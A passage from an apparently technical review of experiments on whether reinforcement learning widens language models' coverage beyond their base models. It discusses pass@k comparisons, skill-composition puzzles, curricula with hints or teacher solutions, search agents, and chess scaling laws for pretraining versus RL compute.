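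Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem about when the base model does better than the RL-trained model at N attempts. Suppose RL leaves no working strategy on at least a share α of problems, and at most a quarter of that share have a base success rate of ln(4/α)/N or less. The base model's pass@N is then higher by more than α/2. With α = 10% and N = 1,024, the cutoff is a success rate of 0.36%, and the base model leads by more than 5 percentage points. A companion result covers benchmarks where many problems have base success rates below 1/(4N), or about 0.024% at 1,024 attempts. On those benchmarks the trained model can do better, because RL amplifies strategies that were too rare to appear in the base model's samples. BoxNet fits that description better than the maths benchmarks do because its starting coverage is low.

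The theory depends on simplifications, such as training problems whose features do not overlap. More importantly, it assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it could not represent RL inventing a new one. The experiments did not establish that RL adds no strategies.

Even so, the model weakens the ceiling claim. As with the easy and hard tasks that shared a skill, the success rate in the invariance-only case could start at one in a billion and still reach 100%, as long as other problems taught the model to prefer that strategy. A developer who had tested the base model with 10,000 attempts would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem, even though one could fairly call the later improvement sharpening.

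### The length of the training runs

Nearly all these comparisons use public models and fairly short runs. The longest GRPO run in the Omni-MATH experiment generated about 920,000 rollouts, and each run by Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million. More training might increase the losses of coverage seen at this scale, as it did between steps 150 and 450 on Omni-MATH, or more varied problems might reverse them. ProRL v2 was trained for 3,000 steps and had two of the five physics wins that Yang confirmed, but across the models in Yang's study, longer training did not predict more reach.

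To test a stronger system, Yue and colleagues compared Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that Mistral trained using only RL, with the model it started from. With one attempt per problem, Magistral solved about 7 more AIME24 problems and 8 more AIME25 problems. Its lead shrank steadily as the number of attempts grew. They also wanted to test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model trained with RL directly after pretraining, but could generate only about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME24 problems would take about 71 days if attempts averaged 10,000 tokens. They could not make the comparison for OpenAI's o1 because its base model was not available.

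In a conference talk on the paper, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RL in the open-source community. They suggested that more compute, more varied training problems, feedback on intermediate steps and interaction with tools might help RL achieve more.

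## Training runs that try to pass the base model's limits

Several groups have looked for a counterexample to the ceiling claim by trying to use RL to make a model reliable at a task its base model never solves. Many of their runs raised success from zero, or from what looked like zero. The interpretation of each result depends on how the model earned its first reward. If it came from a rare success that earlier sampling missed, the base model had been sampled too few times. If the model first succeeded on easier, related tasks, the limit is higher than tests on the hard task suggested. If it learned from worked solutions, it had outside help, so the result provides little evidence about RL alone, but it is relevant to whether more pretraining is the only remedy.

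### Composing skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used made-up string functions so that the tasks could not have appeared in pretraining. A skill in their study means predicting what a function does to a string. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, g(f(cat)) is ttaacc. They made sure that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned the single functions, then ran RL on combinations of them. The trained model could handle combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in its RL training. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already had that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had neither effect.

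The run used only the model's own attempts, so to learn, the model must have solved some of the training combinations unaided near the start. Practice on short combinations improved its performance on longer ones, without separate rewards for the longer ones. Sampling the starting model on long combinations would therefore have understated what RL could do with it. The starting model still limited RL, because it had to solve the short combinations occasionally for training to work.

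In a blog version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions, but it still could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. RL often raised accuracy on each of two separate skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the model still failed when one problem needed both. Some transfer occurred when the two skills were closely related. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

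These results limit how far we can expect practice on easy tasks to help with hard ones. Combining skills seems to be a separate skill that a model has to practise. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks helps single skills more than training on single skills helps combined tasks. For a developer who wants reliable agents, this favours rewarding whole workflows over training each tool call separately, provided the model sometimes completes a whole workflow.

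*Select and Improve* (2026) tested that condition on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Before RL, one model had been trained on worked examples of two-part chains, and another only on the separate parts. Both then underwent RL on chains of three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, even though it could solve every part. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the string experiment, where RL appeared to teach composition to a model trained only on the parts.

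The length of the training tasks may explain the difference. Suppose a model can do each part of a task but passes its result correctly to the next part only 5% of the time. It completes a two-part task once in 20 attempts, which is often enough for RL to work. A five-part task has four of these hand-overs, so the model completes it once in 160,000 attempts. RL would therefore seem able to teach the same model in an experiment with two-part tasks but not in one with five-part tasks.

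### Two operations on a five-digit string

Qu (2026) varied the starting point directly in *Primitives and Paths*. The task has two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Applying F and then G to 52817 gives 28175 and then 58175. Each problem requires two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, so there are only 22 different sequences. A program checks every intermediate string, and the model gets a reward only if the whole solution is correct.

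Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways before RL. Some versions learned F and G separately, some then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combining them, and some never learned G on its own. Each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, then went through 150 GRPO updates, repeated with three random seeds. The table covers the versions that had learned both operations.

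| Model | Worked combinations studied | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
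| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 53.3% | 97.1% |

Without worked examples of combining F and G, the two Qwen models executed each almost perfectly but never combined them, before or after RL. This is a small-scale example of the claimed ceiling. A model can have every skill a solution requires but never combine them, which leaves RL with no successful attempts to reinforce.

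#### How Gemma got started

Gemma failed all 9,600 test attempts before RL and solved nearly half of its attempts afterwards, which looks like a counterexample. But Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each.

If it solved each of those six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts would contain no success about 64% of the time, so the zero on the test set was unsurprising. The strictest published comparisons use 1,024 attempts per problem, which would still miss a solution that rare about 95% of the time. The Gemma result therefore shows that RL can learn from successes too rare for the usual tests to detect reliably, which doesn't refute the ceiling claim. It should also lower confidence in any list of "unsolvable" problems based on a few hundred samples.

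Gemma's success after RL was also uneven across problems. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are nearly equal, so it solved some problems about 95% of the time and never solved the others. The figures average three runs, so one run may have learned the whole task while another barely started to learn it.

#### What a few hundred examples did

One hundred worked combinations were enough for both Qwen models to start improving. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 300 raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 to 75.1% without any RL, while RL on the 100-example version reached only 45.2%. On the other two models, RL added more than the extra examples did. The best versions reached 98.8% and 98.9%, just short of two nines (99%), on a task that a few lines of code can do perfectly.

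Both pass@1 and pass@64 rose. For Qwen3-1.7B with 100 examples, at least 30% of the test problems went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one. RL widened coverage here as measured by sampling, although 64 straight failures before RL don't rule out a rare success.

A program could have generated every one of these examples, so they didn't depend on a larger pretraining run. That makes the result harder to reconcile with the pace claim than distillation results, which the teacher's own pretraining can always explain. But it doesn't show that RL can do without a first success. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same pattern on chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on composed examples reached about 40% when the chains drew on all 21 functions and 48% when they used only the 11 that keep a string's length unchanged. RL then raised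 these to about 50% and 61%, with half the tokens that direct RL had received.

#### Whether the parts predict the outcome

Qu suggests measuring a base model in two ways before starting RL. The first is the usual measure of how often it completes the whole task. The second is how reliably it executes each operation when given the correct intermediate state and told which operation comes next. This second score is that of the weakest operation, because one unreliable step can block the whole task. A further test supplies the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often the model finishes from there. A model that rarely succeeds from the start but often finishes from a later step probably has trouble with planning or with linking steps together.

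The two scores sort tasks into three groups. If a model can execute the steps and sometimes completes the task, RL can make it succeed more often. If it can execute the steps but never completes the task, it needs practice combining them. If it lacks a step, it needs to learn that step first.

The experiment gave little support for the step score. Models trained on G only within 300 worked combinations scored 0–1% when tested on G alone. Yet they used G correctly in some full solutions, and RL raised their pass@1 from 0.1–0.5% to 17–40%. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that the step score predicts anything that whole-solution sampling doesn't.

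*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues for a stricter rule, that RL can build new combinations of skills only if the model already has the separate skills. After RL, a model that had separately learned to use remembered facts and facts in the prompt kept its lead over its pre-RL version up to 512 attempts. Given the same RL data, a model fine-tuned on the combined task without a sufficient grasp of the separate skills had lost its lead at about 32 attempts. A lead that lasts to 512 attempts is good evidence of wider coverage. But Qu's models improved even though they failed the isolated test for G, so either the rule has exceptions or such tests miss skills that a model can use only in context.

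*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and adds ten ways of routing results between them. RL again improved performance on unseen combinations of various depths. Several groups have now found that RL can extend composition beyond its training examples, though mostly on string puzzles. Nobody has shown that Qu's measurements work on real tasks, which rarely come with an agreed list of steps.

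### Starting from zero on harder tasks

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming problems designed to be beyond the starting model, which never solved them even with many attempts. The reward stayed close to zero for a long stretch of training, then rose abruptly, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. The title refers to "grokking", an older term for a network suddenly generalising long after it seemed to have stopped learning.

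The recipe included a warm-up stage that gave partial credit for each test passed. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from sixteen failed programs. If partial credit is given and one program passes three tests while the other fifteen pass two, GRPO gives that program the same advantage as a single fully correct program among fifteen failures. The model can then improve gradually towards a full solution that it has never sampled.

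Partial credit is an exception to the argument for a ceiling, which assumes an all-or-nothing reward. The model still needs attempts that differ in quality, so it couldn't learn a task on which every attempt is equally worthless. Partial credit can also reward the wrong approach, because a program may pass the easy tests with a shortcut that can't be extended to the hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that skills transferred well within a family of problems and could be recombined, but that models remained weak on problems that called for a different kind of solution.

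#### Why a sudden rise is weak evidence of a new ability

Ordinary reinforcement of a rare success can produce a long plateau followed by a jump, which can look like a moment of discovery. Suppose a model solves a family of tasks once in 10,000 attempts, trains in groups of sixteen attempts, and doubles its success rate whenever a group contains a success. The first doubling takes about 625 groups. The second takes about half as many, because successes are now twice as common, and each further doubling halves the number again.

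| Groups of sixteen, in total | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 625 | 0.02% |
| 1,211 | 0.32% |
| 1,249 | 10% |

This run shows almost no progress for 1,200 groups and then improves sharply in the next 40. The assumption that each success doubles the success rate is arbitrary, but any rule in which each success multiplies the odds gives a similar curve. Someone who stopped the run at 1,000 groups would have concluded that the task was impossible for that model. Negative results from short runs are therefore less informative than they look, especially on hard tasks.

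#### Prolonged training

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim for RL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported many tasks on which the starting model failed no matter how many samples they drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. If this result holds up, it would be a counterexample to the claim that RL cannot exceed the base model's limits, since the RL stage used no demonstrations.

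"However many" can only mean up to the largest number of attempts tested, and as with Gemma, that may be too few to find a success that RL can use. The starting model had also learned from a stronger model's solutions before RL began, so not all of its abilities came from its own pretraining.

The model probably earned its first rewards in two ways. The puzzle, programming and instruction-following tasks gave partial credit, and the puzzles came from programs that can produce endless variations, so the model could build up skill on the ones it found manageable. It improved most on logic puzzles, where it started out weak and had presumably seen little similar material, and much less in mathematics.

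That pattern suggests that the base model limits RL least on well-defined tasks that were rare in pretraining. To solve a puzzle with fixed rules, the model may only need to combine familiar operations into a procedure. But ProRL's model was one of the two that did poorly on MATH-Beyond, the benchmark of hard math problems that small open models repeatedly fail. *ProRL* is therefore strong evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems it has failed a few hundred times. It is much weaker evidence that longer training alone will keep increasing the range of problems a model can solve on the tasks people care about.

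### A curriculum with a few teacher solutions

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) focused their help on problems slightly too hard for the model. Each round of their method has three steps.

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts a first success takes.
2. A teacher model writes structured solutions to a few problems near the edge, some that the model solves only rarely and some that it never solved. The model then fine-tunes on them.
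3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems that leans towards the hard end but keeps enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

The next round starts with fresh sampling, so the target changes as the model improves. Over three rounds, each of five models received between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total. The training set had just under 2,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the average of the pass@256 scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

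| Starting model | Before RL | After plain RL | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RL without a teacher lowered it by 0.5. For most models, fewer than 40 teacher solutions a round turned a slight loss of coverage into a clear gain. Qwen3-8B was an exception, because most of its improvement came from plain RL.

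Cai and colleagues also counted individual problems. The five starting models left a total of 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and 226 of those became solvable after training. Since 350 were unsolved afterwards, about 38 problems that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved. The count is questionable, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@256 scores imply about 53 unsolved problems, whereas the count gives 86.

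#### Doubts about the starting scores

Some of the starting models scored suspiciously low. The distilled DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts, although DeepSeek reported a single-attempt score of 86% for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 73.6% of MATH500 in 256 attempts, while Brown and colleagues found that its predecessor solved 82.9% of similar problems in only 100. A tight limit on response length or an awkward answer format could explain such low scores. If so, part of what the models learned from the curriculum may have been to finish within the limit or present answers properly, as in Yang's comparison of models at short token limits.

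The experiment also lacks a run that fine-tunes on the teacher's solutions without RL, so we can't tell how much of the wider coverage came from the fine-tuning and how much from RL. In Qu's experiment, the worked examples alone sometimes accounted for most of the improvement.

If the result holds up under those checks, it mainly affects the claim about pace. A developer who can get a few dozen good solutions to the right problems might widen coverage more cheaply than by pretraining a larger model. As in any distillation, the teacher presumably drew on its own pretraining, but the amount of teaching was tiny. Most of the practical gain was still ordinary sharpening, as single-attempt success on the training problems improved a great deal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number of training problems solved at the first attempt under every random seed rose from 24 to 736, while the number never solved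 fell only from 61 to 51.

### Agents that search for information

An agent can see the result of each action before choosing the next, which lets it get around a limit on models that answer from memory. To find the nationality of a film's director, it can look up the film, read the director's name and then look up the director. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't get the second fact this way, however many attempts it makes.

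#### KARL

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks trained from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. The agent's only tool retrieves passages from a collection of documents. Databricks trained one version to write short reports on biomedical questions. A grader scored each report by how many of the required facts it contained, and three rounds of RL raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0.

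To check whether RL had gone beyond sharpening, the researchers compared each model's best score among k attempts. The trained model's single attempt matched the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen. The trained model scored higher at every k, whereas under the sharpening account the gap should narrow as k grows.

Sixteen attempts is a small number, though, since base models in the mathematics comparisons often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The scores also give partial credit, so a higher best score may mean that reports include six of seven required facts instead of five. That would be a useful improvement, but it wouldn't show that the trained model solved questions the starting model couldn't.

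A second version practised on questions with a single right answer that fits several clues. *KARL* tracks individual questions from the training data over sixteen attempts before and after a round of RL. The trained model solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had never solved at least once. The researchers had left these questions out of training, so the improvement came from practice on others. But if the starting model had a 2.9% chance of solving each one per attempt, another sixteen attempts without any training would have solved about as many. The paper should have included this control, which would have taken little compute.

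The paper's most informative experiment examines how the agent improved. When its record of earlier searches gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. The researchers had one model search and another write the summaries.

| Model that searches | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

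Better summaries alone account for 10 of the 13 points gained. RL rewarded only the final answer, yet it improved a skill that the agent uses repeatedly on every long question. A test of whole solutions can't detect this kind of carry-over in advance. The carry-over also suggests why RL might help more with long tasks than the mathematics results imply, since a general habit can help many times in one long task.

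KARL's training never relied on rewards for questions the model could not answer. For single-answer questions, the training set excluded any that the model always got right or always got wrong. After the first round, the improved agent wrote new questions and attempted them, which replenished the supply of questions at a useful difficulty. Usable biomedical prompts grew from 6,270 to 11,371 between rounds, although the developers could choose how many to generate. The second version's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 59.6%, still well short of 90%.

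#### Five questions gained and one lost

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured success against two budgets, the number of attempts k and the number of search rounds T allowed in each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only exact answers. Half the questions needed two independent searches, and the other half, which they call bridge questions, needed two searches in sequence, like the film example. Each model then made 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind, with up to five rounds of search. The control was a set of 100 mathematics problems that were not used in training and had to be solved without searching.

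| Questions | Solved by the starting model | Solved after RL | Only after RL | Only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (control) | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that RL expanded what the agent can do, and that this expansion is specific to tasks with dependent steps. A net gain of four questions in 100 is too small to support those conclusions. If each of the six questions that only one model solved were equally likely to be solved by either model, a split at least as uneven as 5–1 would occur about 22% of the time. In the control, three problems switched in each direction on a subject that training didn't cover, which shows how easily such differences arise.

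Pooling both kinds of search question gives a 10–2 split, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. There may well be a small gain in coverage, though pooling after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each kind of question splits 5–1, which gives no reason to think that sequential searching differs from the other kind.

RL also lowered single-attempt success on the bridge questions from 36.3% to 33.5%, making the agent less reliable, whereas RL usually raises single-attempt success. The trained agent used 45.5 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, up from 40.1 before training. More variety tends to raise the chance of at least one success while making each attempt less reliable. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature might have had the same effect, but all the attempts used a single temperature.

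Zhai and colleagues define the limit of an agent's ability as what it can solve with unlimited attempts, but they estimate that limit from only 64. None of the five new questions is therefore a counterexample to the ceiling claim. They attribute the result to sharpening, meaning that RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had.

Two other results from the study are firmer. Letting the models search raised pass@64 on the independent-search questions from near zero to above 80%, including for the model with no extra training, so a tool can greatly increase coverage without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions reduced coverage of bridge questions from 77 to 73 and cut the variety of searches by nearly two-thirds. The RL model solved nine of these bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the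 fine-tuned model solved. Demonstrations don't automatically widen coverage, and a narrow set can teach a model to stop trying things that used to work.

### Hints, shorter routes and the need for a first success

Developers can help a model get its first success on a task it can't yet do by showing it solutions, putting a hint in the prompt, giving partial credit, or starting with easier versions. They can also start the model near the end of a solution and gradually move the starting point back. Cai and colleagues list this method, called a reverse curriculum, among the earlier approaches.

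Working backwards from the end of a solution lets RL train on a task that the base model almost never completes. In the earlier twenty-step example, the base model gets each step right only half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If the developer supplies the first sixteen steps of a correct solution, the model finishes 6% of the time, and about 64% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success. RL can then train on the last four steps until the model completes them reliably. The developer next supplies only the first twelve steps and repeats the process.

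These results count against the claim that only more pretraining can raise the limit, most clearly when the examples come from a program or the partial credit comes from a set of tests.

The evidence is much stronger for the claim that a model must sample some success before RL can improve it. In each of these methods, the help works by changing what the model samples. Where nothing changed the samples, as with the two Qwen models that knew only the separate operations, the score stayed at zero after RL. Partial credit loosens the requirement because RL can learn from better and worse failures instead of successes and failures, but the model must still sample some of the better ones.

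These methods also need a source of outside help. A reverse curriculum requires a correct solution, part of which is shown to the model, and hints require a person or model that can write useful ones. This help is easy to provide for string puzzles and for mathematics problems with published answers. For research problems that nobody has solved, there may be no solution to reveal, and partial credit may be hard to define. The base model's limits could therefore matter most on tasks where outside help is hardest to get.

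A model trained with hints may learn to use them well and still fail on problems without them. The hint-based recipes in Yang's comparison had few verifiable new successes on physics. A developer who supplies some of a task's steps during training therefore has to withdraw them gradually and check performance on complete tasks.

Self-play is the clearest case of RL that starts without imitation. Yuan and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and went on to beat the best human players. One side nearly always wins, so even random play earns rewards. An opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where a group of attempts is most likely to contain both wins and losses. Random text almost never ends in a valid proof or a working program, so a language model needs a better starting point, which pretraining supplies. But AlphaZero shows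 that RL doesn't require such a start when exploration can find rewards.

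## Experiments that vary the pretraining

Pretraining gives a language model the starting point that RL needs. The pace claim also implies that developers can add nines of reliability only as fast as they improve that starting point. Researchers can test this directly by changing the pretraining, keeping the RL recipe the same and comparing the trained models. Pretraining a frontier model dozens of times would cost far too much, so they have run these experiments on small models, mostly with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

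### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

Shen and colleagues chose chess because a program can check every move and even small models can learn to play reasonably well. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the Lichess website. Each move took four tokens, and they trained the models on between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens. They then put the models through two further training stages, using the same recipe at every size.

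1. Supervised fine-tuning used 33,000 puzzles. Each example listed several ways the game might continue and then gave the best one, so the model learned to write out candidate lines before choosing a move.
2. RL used GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with eight attempts per puzzle and a reward only for a complete solution.

Each RL run started from a base model that had already been pretrained and fine-tuned. Most of the RL runs used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The test set had 1,480 new puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models rarely solved puzzles at the hardest level, so the overall scores cover only the 1,160 puzzles in the other four.

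RL raised pass@1 at all four sizes, but pass@16 rose clearly only for the smallest.

Even in this simple setting, coverage depended on the format of the fine-tuning examples as well as on pretraining. With the same pretraining, the larger models had a higher pass@16 but a lower pass@1 when the examples included candidate lines than when they contained only the answer.

### A formula for success after RL

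Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is pass@1 on the third and fourth difficulty levels, which contain 554 puzzles.
- L is the pretraining loss, or the model's cross-entropy on human games it has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- C is the RL compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ operations.

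f(L) is the success rate the formula predicts at the reference amount of RL compute, and g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted success after RL very well. The rank correlation between them had a strength of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that loss predicted the order of the runs by success exactly. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. Their gain per tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

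The second effect is modest. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The fitted f(L) is 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85L). The table shows what it implies when RL compute stays at the reference amount.

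| Pretraining loss | Success rate after RL (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.45 | 43% |
| 0.412 | 68% |

The last row is the estimated floor for the loss. Even an infinitely large model with unlimited data could not beat it, because human players choose different moves in the same position. If the formula held all the way to the floor, unlimited pretraining with this amount of RL would still leave the model far short of its first nine (90% accuracy) on these puzzles. This is a long extrapolation, but it shows that pretraining alone is not sufficient under the formula.

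#### How far to trust the fit

The correlation of 0.99 should be treated with some caution because it relies partly on extrapolation. By the paper's method of counting, a 5,000-step run on the 20-million-parameter model uses fewer than 10¹⁹ operations, even if every attempt reaches the length limit. The success rate at 10²⁰ for the smallest models is therefore extrapolated more than tenfold beyond the data. The correlation at lower RL compute is still strong enough to leave little doubt that better pretraining led to better results here.

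Well-pretrained models may also improve faster simply because they are further along the same learning curve. Success usually follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near the top. A poorly pretrained model may still be on the slow early part when a better one has reached the steep middle. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already near the top, and their measured slopes were small despite their pretraining.

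To test the predictions, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its result from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they supplied the actual pretraining loss. When they left out all the runs on the largest model, the error rose to 4.8 points.

They also repeated the experiment in mathematics with one language model of about 1 billion parameters. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. But with only one model size, the versions trained on more tokens always have lower loss, so the mathematics runs can't separate the effects of the two.

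### Does pretraining move the ceiling?

A straight line has no ceiling, so the formula can't settle whether one exists. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had proposed an S-shaped curve for RL on a fixed starting model:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling with unlimited RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is. Estimating A requires runs long enough for the success rate to level off, and only the 20-million-parameter chess models were trained that long. Shen and colleagues estimate that larger models would need roughly ten times as much RL compute.

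The ten runs at that size started from models pretrained for different lengths of time. Their estimated ceilings on the four easier levels ranged from 12% to 47%, and the better-pretrained models tended to have higher ceilings. This is the most direct evidence here that pretraining can set a limit on RL, since model size and the RL recipe did not change.

The relationship is looser than Shen and colleagues suggest. They write that better-pretrained models have "strictly higher" ceilings, but the rank correlation between ceiling and loss was only 0.73 in magnitude, so several runs were out of order. A straight line still explained 90% of the variation, probably because a few widely separated runs accounted for most of that variation.

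The ceilings also come from a single RL recipe. A different set of training puzzles, or partial credit for finding the first few moves, might raise A without any change to the pretraining. Results from a tiny model that levels off below 50% are also weak evidence about whether a large one would level off at 99% or 99.99%.

### Why the line can't predict the third nine

The straight-line formula is an approximation to the S-shaped curve, and it works only over a short stretch. On the S-shaped curve, the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute is

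γ · ln 10 · (R − R₀)/(A − R₀) · (A − R).

The last factor, A − R, is the distance left to the ceiling. It shrinks to zero as R approaches A, so the gains shrink too. A straight line would keep rising at the same rate and eventually pass 100%.

The error is especially bad for nines of reliability. Going from 90% to 99% takes 9 percentage points, but going from 99% to 99.9% takes only 0.9, so on a straight line each nine would require a smaller move along the horizontal axis than the one before. The table compares a line with two S-shaped curves that have almost the same slope in the middle, assuming that γ is 0.5 and that the success rate before RL is close to zero.

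| Curve | Gain per tenfold RL compute, mid-curve | Extra RL compute from 90% to 99% | Extra RL compute from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28.8 points | 2.1 times | 1.07 times |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 100% | 28.8 points | 121 times | 102 times |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 99.5% | 28.6 points | 437 times | Never reaches it |

Measurements taken only at success rates near 50% could not distinguish these three curves, yet the curves differ on whether reaching the third nine (99.9% success) is very easy, very hard or impossible. The chess formula's typical error of 1.9 percentage points is also 19 times the 0.1% failure rate that three nines allow. The 554 puzzles are too few to measure a failure rate that low, since a single failed puzzle counts for 0.18%.

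A useful experiment on the third nine (99.9% reliability) would be to train base models with different pretraining until each fails less than 1% of the time, then test them on thousands of tasks. Simple tasks would be enough, so the experiment would not need frontier models. Models of 1 to 2 billion parameters came close to 99% on Qu's operations on five-digit strings.

### How to divide the compute

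Developers can divide compute between pretraining and RL, and the best split shows which stage limits the model. If pretraining were the only limit, extra RL would soon improve the model very little, and most of any added compute should go to pretraining.

Shen and colleagues counted about six operations per parameter for each pretraining token. An RL token takes about ten, because the model generates the text, a reference copy scores it, and training then updates the weights. For a given amount of total compute, longer pretraining gave a better starting model but left less for RL.

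At small budgets, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining. As budgets grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gave a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The exact percentages are uncertain because splits some distance from the best one did nearly as well, but the upward trend held.

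This counts against the strongest version of the pace claim, at least for pass@1 at these small budgets. Pretraining still matters, since most of the compute went to it even at the largest budgets. The best plan was to increase compute for both pretraining and RL, with RL compute growing faster.

The pass@16 results support the pace claim more. In the larger models, extra pretraining could raise pass@16 when extra RL did not. A model's pass@1 can't exceed its pass@16, so if RL keeps raising pass@1 without ever raising pass@16, pass@1 must eventually stop improving. A developer would then need to raise pass@16, which extra pretraining did in these experiments. But 16 attempts is a small number, and a flat average can hide gains on some puzzles and losses on others.

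### What RL did to individual moves

A chess position has a short list of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how likely one 50-million-parameter model was to choose each move before and after RL. They sorted the changes into several types, three of which matter most.

- The right move was already among the model's three favourites, and RL made it more likely. This was the most common change on easy puzzles.
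- The right move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three. This became more common as puzzles got harder.
- The right move stayed outside the top three, and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

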